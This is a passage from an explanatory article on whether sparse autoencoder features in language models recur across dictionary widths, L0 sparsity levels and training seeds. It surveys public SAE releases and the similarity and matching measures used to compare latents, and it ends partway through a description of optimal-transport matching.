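# Do sparse autoencoder features recur across dictionary widths, sparsity levels and training seeds?

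## What does a sparse autoencoder learn, and why ask whether its features recur?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It learns to rebuild each snapshot of that activity as a weighted sum of a few directions, drawn from a list of thousands or millions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, look at which inputs activate each direction and give it a label such as "Arabic script". They often treat the whole list as an inventory of what the model represents. But the SAE is itself trained, with settings that researchers choose, and another run on the same layer of the same model may produce a different list. It is then unclear which entries reflect the model itself.

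### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

Most current language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the vector that runs through the stack the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Every block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The numbers in the stream, or in the hidden units of an MLP, are the model's activations for that token.

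Reading activations one number at a time, by asking which inputs make a given MLP neuron fire, works badly because neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to expect one meaning per number in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that the individual coordinates do have some special status in practice, and provisionally attributes this to the Adam optimizer, the standard training algorithm. If that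 is right, their special status is an accident of training and not evidence that each coordinate stands for a concept.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a model encodes many more features than its hidden vectors have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed the idea in small artificial networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still states it in the same form. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each representing one feature. If only the first feature is present, with strength *t*, the readings along the three directions are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers the correct strengths exactly. If all three features are present at equal strength, however, the directions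 cancel and give the zero vector, just as if no features were present. The scheme therefore depends on features seldom occurring together.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that if two features lie on perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. In either case, the remedy is to look for directions other than the neuron axes. Under superposition, there should be more feature directions than dimensions.

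### The equations

Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues both used SAEs for this search. An SAE takes an activation vector *x* with *n* entries and computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. It produces *M* numbers, with *M* usually much larger than *n*, and the activation function σ sets most of them to zero and lets none be negative. The second is the decoder. If $d_i$ is the *i*-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder computes

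$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

a constant vector plus a sum of directions, each weighted by how strongly its unit is active. The set of directions $d_i$ is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make a loss small over a very large sample of activations (8 billion in the work of Bricken and colleagues):

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

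The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises too much activity in *f*(*x*), and the coefficient λ sets its weight relative to the first. The loss uses no labels specifying which features to learn, and it does not depend on what the language model later does with *x*.

Finding the best sparse combination for each *x* from a given dictionary is a hard problem in general, and there are stronger algorithms for it than the SAE's encoder, which is one matrix multiplication followed by σ. Bricken and colleagues preferred the weaker encoder partly because it can handle huge datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might find structure that the language model can't use, since the model's own MLP layers are about as simple as the encoder.

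SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The original method uses a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and an L1 penalty, the sum of the entries of *f*(*x*). The penalty drives weak activations to zero, but it also shrinks strong ones. For example, if a single unit should have the value 1 and λ = 1, the loss is (1 − *f*)² + *f*, which is smallest at *f* = 1/2. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every $d_i$ would also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so trainers hold each $d_i$ at length one.

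Later designs mostly try to separate the decision whether a unit is active from the estimate of how active it is:

- The Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, has one path that decides which units are on and another that sets their size. The L1 penalty applies to the on/off path only.
- TopK, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied to GPT-2 small and GPT-4, keeps the *k* largest values for each token and zeroes the rest, so that it needs no penalty.
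- BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the *n* × *k* largest values across a batch of *n* tokens. Some tokens can then use more units than others. After training, a fixed threshold takes over from the batch rule.
- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) proposed for SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*, gives every unit its own learned threshold. Values below it become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty counts active units directly, and training uses an approximate gradient because a count has no useful slope.

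### Width, L0 and seed

Before training, somebody has to fix three things that nothing in the language model dictates. (The layer is also a choice, but a comparison between dictionaries normally holds it constant.)

Width is the number of units, *M*, which the researcher chooses. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 units on the same 512-neuron layer. Shi and colleagues stress that width is a setting of the SAE, not an estimate of how many features the model has.

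L0 is the average number of units active per token. The experimenter sets it directly as *k* with TopK, but with L1 or JumpReLU can only adjust λ and measure the resulting L0. For a given design and width, a higher L0 generally gives a better reconstruction, commonly measured by explained variance, the share of the variance in the activations that $\hat{x}$ captures. There is no agreed point at which to stop raising L0.

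The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, especially the initial weights. Researchers have reasons for choosing a particular width or L0, but the seed is arbitrary, which makes it useful to vary. A clean test holds everything else fixed. For example, Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained every SAE on the same data in the same order and changed only the initial weights.

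### Latents are not features

The literature uses the word "feature" for two things, and the question of recurrence is hard to state without distinguishing them. A latent is one learned unit of an SAE, made up of a row of the encoder, the matching column of the decoder, and the activations they produce. A feature is a property of the input or of the model, such as "this text is in Arabic script", which a latent may or may not represent. Paulo and Belrose distinguish the terms this way. Shi and colleagues argue that the method is supposed to test whether latents correspond to the model's features, so calling latents "features" would assume the answer. Older papers often use the terms differently. In the Gated SAE paper, for example, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reserve "feature" for the learned directions, whether or not they are interpretable.

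The distinction matters in practice because several latents can respond to what most people would call one feature. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent for which the label "Arabic script" seems fair, since Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. In their examples, however, this latent does not activate on the Arabic prefix for "the", and a second latent does. Several others also respond to Arabic and related scripts.

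### The same function with different weights

Comparing two dictionaries has a complication that a toy SAE with three latents makes plain. Let activations have two dimensions and let the decoder directions be

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (0, 1), \quad d_3 = (-1, 0),$$

with encoder rows equal to these directions, a ReLU, and no biases. The input (3, 2) gives latent activations (3, 2, 0), and the decoder returns 3·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 1) = (3, 2). Now list the same latents in the order $d_3, d_1, d_2$, moving encoder rows and decoder columns together. The activations become (0, 3, 2), and the reconstruction is again (3, 2). It is the same for any other input too: the two SAEs compute one function. Compare their decoders column by column, however, and the cosine similarities (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones, −1 for opposites) are −1, 0 and 0. On that reckoning two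 identical dictionaries have nothing in common.

*M* latents can be ordered in *M*! ways, so independent runs have essentially no chance of producing the same order. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), reordering and positive rescaling are the only changes that leave an SAE exactly the same, and unit-length decoder columns already rule out rescaling. Any fair comparison therefore has to match latents across runs before measuring how similar they are.

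### Four places a latent could come from

Much of the interest in SAEs rests on the hope that features would match almost perfectly from one SAE to another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of such hoped-for units canonical if it is unique (there are no variant sets), complete (it contains all the necessary features) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Bricken and colleagues had conjectured something similar, an idealised set of "true features" that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary could be arbitrarily large. They stayed agnostic on whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

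Recurrence is most directly evidence about uniqueness, or whether there is a single correct dictionary. If two equally good dictionaries differ, at least one of them is not that dictionary. Agreement doesn't show that the latents are atomic or the dictionary complete, since every run could learn the same compound latent or miss the same feature.

Inspecting latents to see whether they make sense cannot show whether they recur, either. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that automatic labelling can produce plausible descriptions even in random settings, so a latent that looks meaningful may not appear in another run.

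A dictionary could contain a latent for French legal text for several reasons. The model may have learned to distinguish such text and use the distinction later in its computation. The SAE's training text may include many French legal documents that are so regular that even an untrained network would give them similar activations. The training objective may also favor such a latent. As Shi and colleagues explain, one latent for a conjunction uses less of the sparsity budget than separate latents for its two parts, so an SAE can gain from a "French and legal" latent even if the model handles French and law separately. Finally, the latent could be an accident of a single run, and an SAE with different initial weights would have divided up the activations another way.

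Different comparisons test different parts of this.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Source under test |
|---|---|---|
| Seed of the SAE | Model, text, width, L0, type of SAE | The single run |
| Width | Model, text, type of SAE | The training objective, through the number of latents available |
| L0 | Model, text, width, type of SAE | The training objective, through the pressure towards sparsity |
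| Text on which the SAE trains | Model, SAE settings | The text |
| Language model | Text, SAE settings | The model |

A latent that recurs under a new seed has passed only the test in the first row, and may still come from the text or the objective. The last row needs the most care. Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers on the same dataset from different seeds and compared their dictionaries. A latent that appears in both is not a quirk of one network's weights, but it could still come from the text both networks learned from. They therefore also trained an SAE on a version of the first transformer in which they had randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix. Shuffling keeps the overall spread of the weights but destroys what the network had learned, so a latent that still appears does not depend on that learning.

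Changing a dictionary's width can also change its sparsity. Leask and colleagues trained a series of SAEs on GPT-2 small with the same penalty coefficient, and L0 rose from 35.2 at width 768 to 43.8 at width 6,144. A difference between those two dictionaries could therefore come from width or sparsity.

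## Which released dictionaries let outsiders vary width, sparsity or seed?

Training SAEs on a large model is expensive, so many researchers who compare dictionaries start from published ones. Two sets exist for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. One is the eight dictionaries that Leask and colleagues used. The other comes from OpenAI, and Neuronpedia's *2-MLP_32K-OAI* page documents part of it. Google DeepMind has published two much larger suites for Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the second. Llama Scope is a similar suite for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, came with its own dictionaries, and EleutherAI's *sae_overlap* repository holds the saved weights from Paulo and Belrose's seed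 experiments.

In the table, 16K stands for 16,384 latents, 1M for 1,048,576, and so on. A dash marks a blank entry.

| Release | Model and site | Widths | L0 levels | Seeds per setting | Type and training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 layer 8 | GPT-2 small, residual stream | 768 to 98,304, in doublings | One per width, 35.2 to 43.9 | 1 | ReLU, 300M |
| OpenAI | GPT-2 small, MLP outputs | 32K | Fixed by *k* | – | TopK |
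| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three sites in every layer; three layers of 27B | 16K to 1M | Several per width | 1 | JumpReLU, 4B to 16B |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, three sites in every layer | 16K to 1M | Targets of 10, 50 and 150 at four layers, 10 and 100 across all layers | Several, but at one width and L0 only | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, every layer | 32K and 128K | One per width | 1 | – |
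| SAEBench | Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B | 4K, 16K and 65K | Six | 1 | Seven types, hundreds of millions |
| sae_overlap | Mainly Pythia-160M, MLP output | 768 to 131K | *k* = 32, some at 128 | Nine at 32K, two at other widths | Mainly TopK, 8B |

Llama Scope and SAEBench each have exactly as many dictionaries as settings, so they include only one seed per setting. Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries, covering 32 layers, four kinds of dictionary per layer and two widths (32 × 4 × 2 = 256). *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts 252 dictionaries in SAEBench, covering seven types, three widths, two models and six sparsity levels (7 × 3 × 2 × 6 = 252).

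### L0 drifts when width changes

In the GPT-2 layer 8 suite, Leask and colleagues kept the dataset, the number of tokens and the penalty coefficient λ the same at all eight widths, so L0 could vary from one width to another.

| Width | L0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
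| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Nearly all the drift in L0 is at the narrow end. Between 768 and 6,144 latents, L0 rises by about a quarter, and some of the fall in error over that range may come from using more latents per token. Between 6,144 and 98,304 latents, L0 hardly changes but the error falls by another 30%, which is hard to attribute to L0. Pairs from the upper part of the suite are therefore better for isolating the effect of width. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, by Bussmann and Leask, describes a method for moving latents from one SAE into another. The stitching experiments use this method to step through the five narrowest dictionaries, where L0 drifts most.

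This suite also covers only one layer of one small model and offers no choice of L0 at a given width. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal width with each other, but their list of open weights contains only one per width. The OpenAI dictionaries cannot provide that comparison either. Those on Neuronpedia for the MLP outputs share the model and text dataset with the layer 8 suite, but they differ in site, SAE type and the length of text the model read at once (64 tokens against a maximum of 128). If a latent from one set is missing in the other, any of these differences could be the cause.

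Gemma Scope offers a choice of L0. Lieberum and colleagues trained several SAEs at each width with different values of λ, which expanded the release from more than 400 main SAEs to over 2,000 in total. The available L0 levels don't match across widths, though. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* repository has 65K dictionaries with L0 of 21, 38, 72, 141 and 297, while the 1M dictionaries include L0 of 19, 26, 58, 107 and 207. A careful user would pick the nearest pair, here 21 and 19. Leask and colleagues similarly chose a 16K and a 32K dictionary from Gemma Scope with L0 of 43.4 and 41.5.

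Lieberum and colleagues also released a "feature-splitting" suite specifically for comparing widths. It contains residual-stream SAEs at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, with widths doubling from 16K to 524K latents and matching values of λ. The suite excludes the 1M dictionaries because they were trained with a different range of λ. Users still have to check L0, because matching λ does not guarantee matching L0, as the GPT-2 numbers show.

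For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues changed the penalty so that training aims at a chosen L0. If the target is *L*\*, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\,\bigl(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L^*\bigr)^2,$$

where ‖*f*(*x*)‖₀ is the number of active latents. It is zero at the target and grows in both directions, so an SAE with too few active latents pays as well as one with too many. That should hold L0 much steadier across widths than a fixed λ does. The labels on the released files are looser than the targets, though: in Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* model card "small" covers L0 from 10 to 20 and "medium" from 30 to 60. Two "medium" dictionaries could differ by a factor of two, and users should read the exact value from the configuration file that comes with each SAE.

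TopK sets L0 to *k* at any width, so it avoids the problem as long as the experimenter keeps *k* fixed. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), however, compares seeds with *k* = 32 at widths of 512 and 4,096, but with *k* = 64 at 32,768. The share of latents with a match in another seed falls from 87.0% at 4,096 latents to 54.5% at 32,768. Paulo and Belrose found that raising either width or *k* reduces the overlap between seeds, so one cannot tell from those two figures how much of the drop is due to width.

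### Training length changes too

Lieberum and colleagues trained their 16K dictionaries on 4 billion tokens, their 1M dictionaries on 16 billion, and all the others on 8 billion. So even within the feature-splitting suite, the narrowest dictionary had half as much training data as the rest.

The amount of training data can affect which latents an SAE learns even when width and sparsity stay fixed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from between 5 million and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a close counterpart in the reference was 2% at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller token counts. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations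 about equally well even when the latents of one would still change substantially with more data. Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on far more tokens, and going from 4 to 16 billion could have a much smaller effect, but outsiders can't check this from the finished weights.

Even if every width is trained on the same number of tokens, latents in wider dictionaries get less training on average. In the GPT-2 suite, each latent of the 768-wide dictionary is active about 14 million times on average over the 300 million training tokens (300 million × 35.2 / 768). At 98,304 latents, the average is about 134,000, a hundred times fewer. Gemma Scope's schedule only partly makes up for this. The 1M dictionaries have 64 times as many latents as the 16K ones but were trained on four times as many tokens, so at equal L0 each latent gets a sixteenth of the activations on average. A rare latent that appears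 only in the wide dictionary may also have had little training.

The order of the data is a smaller uncertainty. Lieberum and colleagues had several training jobs draw batches from a shared server. The jobs ran at different speeds, partly because they trained dictionaries of different widths, and did not necessarily see the same data in the same order. The team accepted this because the setup was more efficient.

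### One seed throughout Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope lets outsiders compare SAEs of different widths and L0s on a larger scale than any earlier suite, but it doesn't let them compare seeds. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose in personal communication that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed.

The shared seed may also affect comparisons between layers. Lieberum and colleagues started each SAE with random decoder directions of length one and copied them into the encoder. With the same seed and matrix shape, latent 500 at layer 11 and latent 500 at layer 12 begin as the same direction. They also train on related activations, because the residual stream at layer 12 is the stream at layer 11 plus what one more layer has added. The two latents may well end up close together for these reasons alone. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and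 Gavrilov, 2024) matched latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2 with good results, which Paulo and Belrose think probably depend on the shared seed. Their inference is reasonable, but confirming it would take SAEs with different seeds at each layer. If they are right, the shared seed complicates one intended use of the suite, because persistent features across adjacent layers are among the open problems that Lieberum and colleagues hoped outsiders would study with it.

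Two Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer, with the same width but different L0, also share their starting directions. This partly helps a test of L0, because the random start doesn't vary too. But latents probably recur between them more often than they would between independent runs. Dictionaries of different widths have matrices of different shapes, and whether they share any starting directions depends on how the code draws its random numbers.

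Gemma Scope 2 partly fixes this. McDougall and colleagues trained a larger range of SAEs at four layers of each model, and included additional random seeds there for exactly one combination of width and L0. Outsiders can now measure seed dependence at several depths in models of up to 27 billion parameters, but not how it changes with width or L0, because every other combination has a single run. They also can't use the extra seeds to rerun the adjacent-layer test, because the four layers are not adjacent (in the 270M model they are 5, 9, 12 and 15).

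Agreement between the new seeds may not carry over to other SAEs, such as the plain JumpReLU SAEs of the first suite, because either of two training choices could affect it. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions a penalty on latents that are active too often, and a version of the Matryoshka loss, which makes smaller subsets of the dictionary reconstruct the activations on their own. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues continued training from the base models' dictionaries instead of starting from scratch. A latent that appears in both the base and chat dictionaries may have survived from the starting point, so the match is not evidence that two independent runs found the same thing.

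### Several seeds at several widths

The sae_overlap repository is the only one of these releases with more than one seed at more than one width. Its main set is nine SAEs that differ only in seed, each with 32K latents, trained on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, a small open model from EleutherAI. Other folders hold a dictionary of 768 latents, a second seed at 4K latents, a version with *k* = 128, and a second seed for GPT-2 that covers MLP outputs and the residual stream at several layers.

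Varying both width and seed in one release provides a baseline that the GPT-2 layer 8 suite and Gemma Scope lack. Suppose that half the latents in a 4K dictionary have no close counterpart in a 32K dictionary. Some of that loss may come from the change of seed rather than width, so a researcher can compare two 4K dictionaries trained with different seeds to see how many latents lack a close counterpart even at the same width. Only the excess over that number needs explaining by width.

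The main weakness is scale, because Pythia-160M is much smaller than the models on which people want to use SAEs, and most of the systematic variation is among SAEs trained on one MLP. Paulo and Belrose also trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, where fewer latents recurred than on the small models, but those dictionaries were also wider.

SAEBench includes seven types of SAE at the same three widths, which makes it the best public source for separating the effect of SAE type from the effects of width and sparsity. Its TopK dictionaries also allow comparisons across widths without L0 changing. But each setting has only one run, so a difference between, say, a Gated and a JumpReLU dictionary includes an unknown contribution from the seed.

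### Why several widths are common and several seeds are not

Computation and storage demands partly explain which variations are available. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss, but notes that combining several seeds takes more computation. Gemma Scope already used over a fifth of the computation that went into training GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of disk space to store activations.

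But compute alone cannot explain the pattern. Once the activations are on disk, training another seed takes about as much compute as training another L0 level, and Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at several L0 levels for every width. A more likely reason is that these suites are tools for other researchers. Someone choosing a dictionary may want finer latents or a better reconstruction, and Google recommends 64K or 256K latents and a medium L0 for most purposes. No user has a reason to prefer one seed to another, so a second seed is useful only to people studying SAEs themselves.

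Comparing dictionaries can be slow even when their weights are available. When EleutherAI computed the best one-to-one matching between two dictionaries of 131K latents, a standard implementation took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory. The running time grows with the cube of the width, so the same method would take about 170 days on two dictionaries of 1M latents.

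## How can one tell whether two latents are the same feature?

To compare dictionaries, a researcher has to choose a similarity measure for latents, a rule for pairing them, and a score for the dictionary as a whole. Published figures for how many latents recur differ partly because researchers make these choices differently.

### Four measures of similarity

Take latent *i* of one SAE, with encoder row $w_i$, decoder direction $d_i$ and activation $f_i(x)$. Take latent *j* of another SAE trained at the same place in the same model, with $w'_j$, $d'_j$ and $f'_j(x)$. There are four obvious things to compare:

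- Decoder similarity is the cosine between $d_i$ and $d'_j$. It compares what the latents add to the reconstruction when they are active.
- Encoder similarity is the cosine between $w_i$ and $w'_j$. It compares what the latents respond to, but leaves out the bias and any threshold, so two latents with identical rows can still be active on different tokens.
- Activation similarity compares where the latents are active and how strongly. A common form is
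$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f'_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_j'^2]}},$$
where 𝔼 is the average over a sample of text. It is 1 if the two activations are always proportional and 0 if the latents are never active together.
- Causal similarity compares effects on the model. The researcher subtracts $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the model's activation, lets the later layers run, and records how the output changes. After doing the same for latent *j*, the researcher takes the cosine between the two changes.

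Decoder and encoder similarity can be computed from the weights alone. Activation similarity requires a sample of text, and the result depends on the sample. Causal similarity also requires running the later layers again for every latent, so few studies use it.

### How far the measures can disagree

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that decoder similarity and activation similarity do not constrain each other, even when the reconstruction is exact. Suppose all model activations lie along one direction *g*, and one latent is active at strengths up to 2 and another at strengths above 2. Both have decoder direction *g*, so their decoder similarity is 1, but they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0. Conversely, suppose every model activation is a multiple of $g_1 + g_2$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular,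 and the dictionary has one latent for each. The two latents always activate equally, but their decoder similarity is 0.

The proof shows that the two measures can disagree, but not how often they do. Training should discourage the second arrangement in particular, because one latent along $g_1 + g_2$ would give the same reconstruction with half as many active latents. In practice the two measures tend to agree. Leask and colleagues compared the GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents and found that the measures were closely related (R² = 0.87) among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5. They used decoder similarity for the rest of their work, partly because it takes less compute. One pair in their data with a cosine of 0.99 is active on the same inputs, while a latent for "make sure" in the wider dictionary has a cosine of no more than about 0.3 with any latent in the narrower one.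 This is good evidence for using decoder cosines on similar dictionaries, but it comes from two narrow ReLU dictionaries at one layer.

Causal similarity also depends on how later layers use the latents. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if those layers were linear, causal similarity would be the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two decoder directions after the layers transform them. Two latents that are never active together would then have a causal similarity of zero, whatever their directions. Nearly parallel directions can also have opposite effects. The decoder directions (0.99, 0.14) and (0.99, −0.14) have a cosine of 0.96, but if later layers depend only on the second coordinate, one latent raises the output and the other lowers it.

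Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured how often matched latents have the same effect on a vision encoder's output. Vision encoders turn images into vectors, so the numbers may not carry over to language models. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds and paired sampled latents with counterparts chosen by decoder cosine, which gave 2,560 pairs. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two effects was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first effect. The pass rates were 12%, 41% and 70%. Li also tested copies of the SAEs that had the same decoders but had their encoder rows moved to different latents. None of the 640 pairs in this test passed, although each had a decoder cosine of exactly 1.

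Li could predict most outcomes without running the later layers. At the layer itself, the squared difference between what the two latents contribute, relative to the squared size of the first contribution, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho,$$

where *c* is the decoder cosine, ρ the activation similarity and *r* the size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. Predicting a pass whenever this is at most 0.25 gave the wrong answer for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based on decoder and encoder cosines was wrong for 57 to 86. For most purposes, then, measuring activations as well as directions seems to capture nearly all that a causal test would add.

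### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching

Once there is a similarity for every pair of latents, the researcher has to decide which pairs to count. Suppose two dictionaries with three latents each have these decoder cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each A latent with the largest entry in its row. A1 and A2 both match B1, and A3 matches B3. The mean of these entries is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.83, and with a threshold of 0.7 all three A latents have a counterpart. Matching from B to A uses the largest entry in each column. B2's best match is A2 at 0.60, so the mean falls to 0.77 and only two of the three B latents have a counterpart. The result depends on the direction of the comparison because several latents can share one nearest neighbour.

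One-to-one matching gives every latent a different partner and picks the pairing with the largest total cosine. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility. Here the best pairing is A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, with a total of 2.30 and a mean of 0.77, and two of the three pairs are above 0.7. The result is the same whether A is matched to B or B to A. But the algorithm will break up a very close pair if that raises the total. If the cosine between A1 and B2 were 0.80 instead of 0.30, pairing A1–B2 and A2–B1 would raise the total to 2.35, and A1 would no longer be matched with B1, despite their cosine of 0.95.

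The choice between one-to-one matching and nearest neighbours seems to matter little for dictionaries of equal width. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm, which matches one-to-one, pairs most latents with their nearest neighbours, and that the share of latents they count as shared is almost the same under either rule. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of latents matched under the two rules had an overlap equal to 97.8% of their union. The choice matters much more when widths differ, because a one-to-one matching between 4,096 and 32,768 latents leaves seven-eighths of the wide dictionary without a partner, however similar the two dictionaries are. Researchers studying width therefore tend to use nearest neighbours and have to state which dictionary they start from.

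### Turning matches into a score

The oldest commonly used score is mean maximum cosine similarity, which takes each feature in one dictionary, finds its highest cosine similarity to any feature in another, and averages the results. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) traces it to work from 2022 that compared a learned dictionary with a known correct one. Language models have no known correct dictionary, so researchers substituted a second learned one, often larger.

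Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule and count latents instead of averaging. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows. A latent counts as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. This excludes pairs that write the same direction but respond to different inputs, when the difference shows in their encoder rows. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a version of this count alongside the mean maximum cosine and the share of latents that have any neighbour with a cosine above 0.7. It also leaves out latents whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine of 0.1 or less, since these have mostly collapsed in training and would only add to the unmatched latents.

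Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid a threshold. Their pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC, is the mean absolute cosine under the best one-to-one matching π:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{M}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{|\langle d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d'_{\pi(i)}\rVert}.$$

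Reordering the directions, rescaling them or flipping their signs does not change the score. Ignoring the sign is standard in dictionary learning, where coefficients can be negative, but it is slightly too lenient for SAEs. Their activations cannot be negative, so latents that point in opposite directions cannot serve the same function.

An average also doesn't show how agreement is distributed across latents. A PW-MCC of 0.80 could mean that 80% of latents have perfect counterparts and the rest have none, or that every latent has a counterpart with a similarity of 0.80. A threshold of 0.7 would count 80% of latents as shared in the first case and 100% in the second.

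Spare capacity also lowers PW-MCC. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data built from 80 known directions. The match to the known directions was 0.95, but PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77. They explain that several latents can match one true direction about equally well, so different runs settle on different ones. Part of the gap also arises because matching against the 80 known directions uses only the best 80 latents, while PW-MCC pairs all 160.

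Gerasimov and colleagues score individual latents. They train *N* + 1 SAEs that differ only in seed, pick one as the anchor, and estimate each anchor latent's reappearance probability as

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Bigl\{\max_j \cos\bigl(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\bigr) \ge 0.7\Bigr\},$$

the fraction of the other SAEs in which it has a neighbour at 0.7 or above. They call a latent stable if the fraction is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. Averaged over all latents, this is just the average share of latents with a nearest neighbour above the threshold. What it adds is the spread. If two dictionaries share half their latents, it could be that half the latents always recur and half never do, or that every latent recurs half the time. A comparison of two seeds cannot distinguish these.

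The measure needs many seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment uses 96 SAEs, so a latent must reappear in at least 91 of the other 95 to count as stable. With nine SAEs, it would have to reappear in all eight others, and a latent whose true probability of reappearing is 0.9 would meet that requirement 43% of the time.

### Letting one latent match several

All these rules compare latents one pair at a time, which is awkward if one dictionary uses a single latent where another uses three. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution of mass onto another as cheaply as possible. It works as follows:

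1. Give each latent a weight equal to its energy, 𝔼[$f_i^2$], and divide by the total so that each dictionary's weights sum to one. A latent that is often and strongly active gets more weight.
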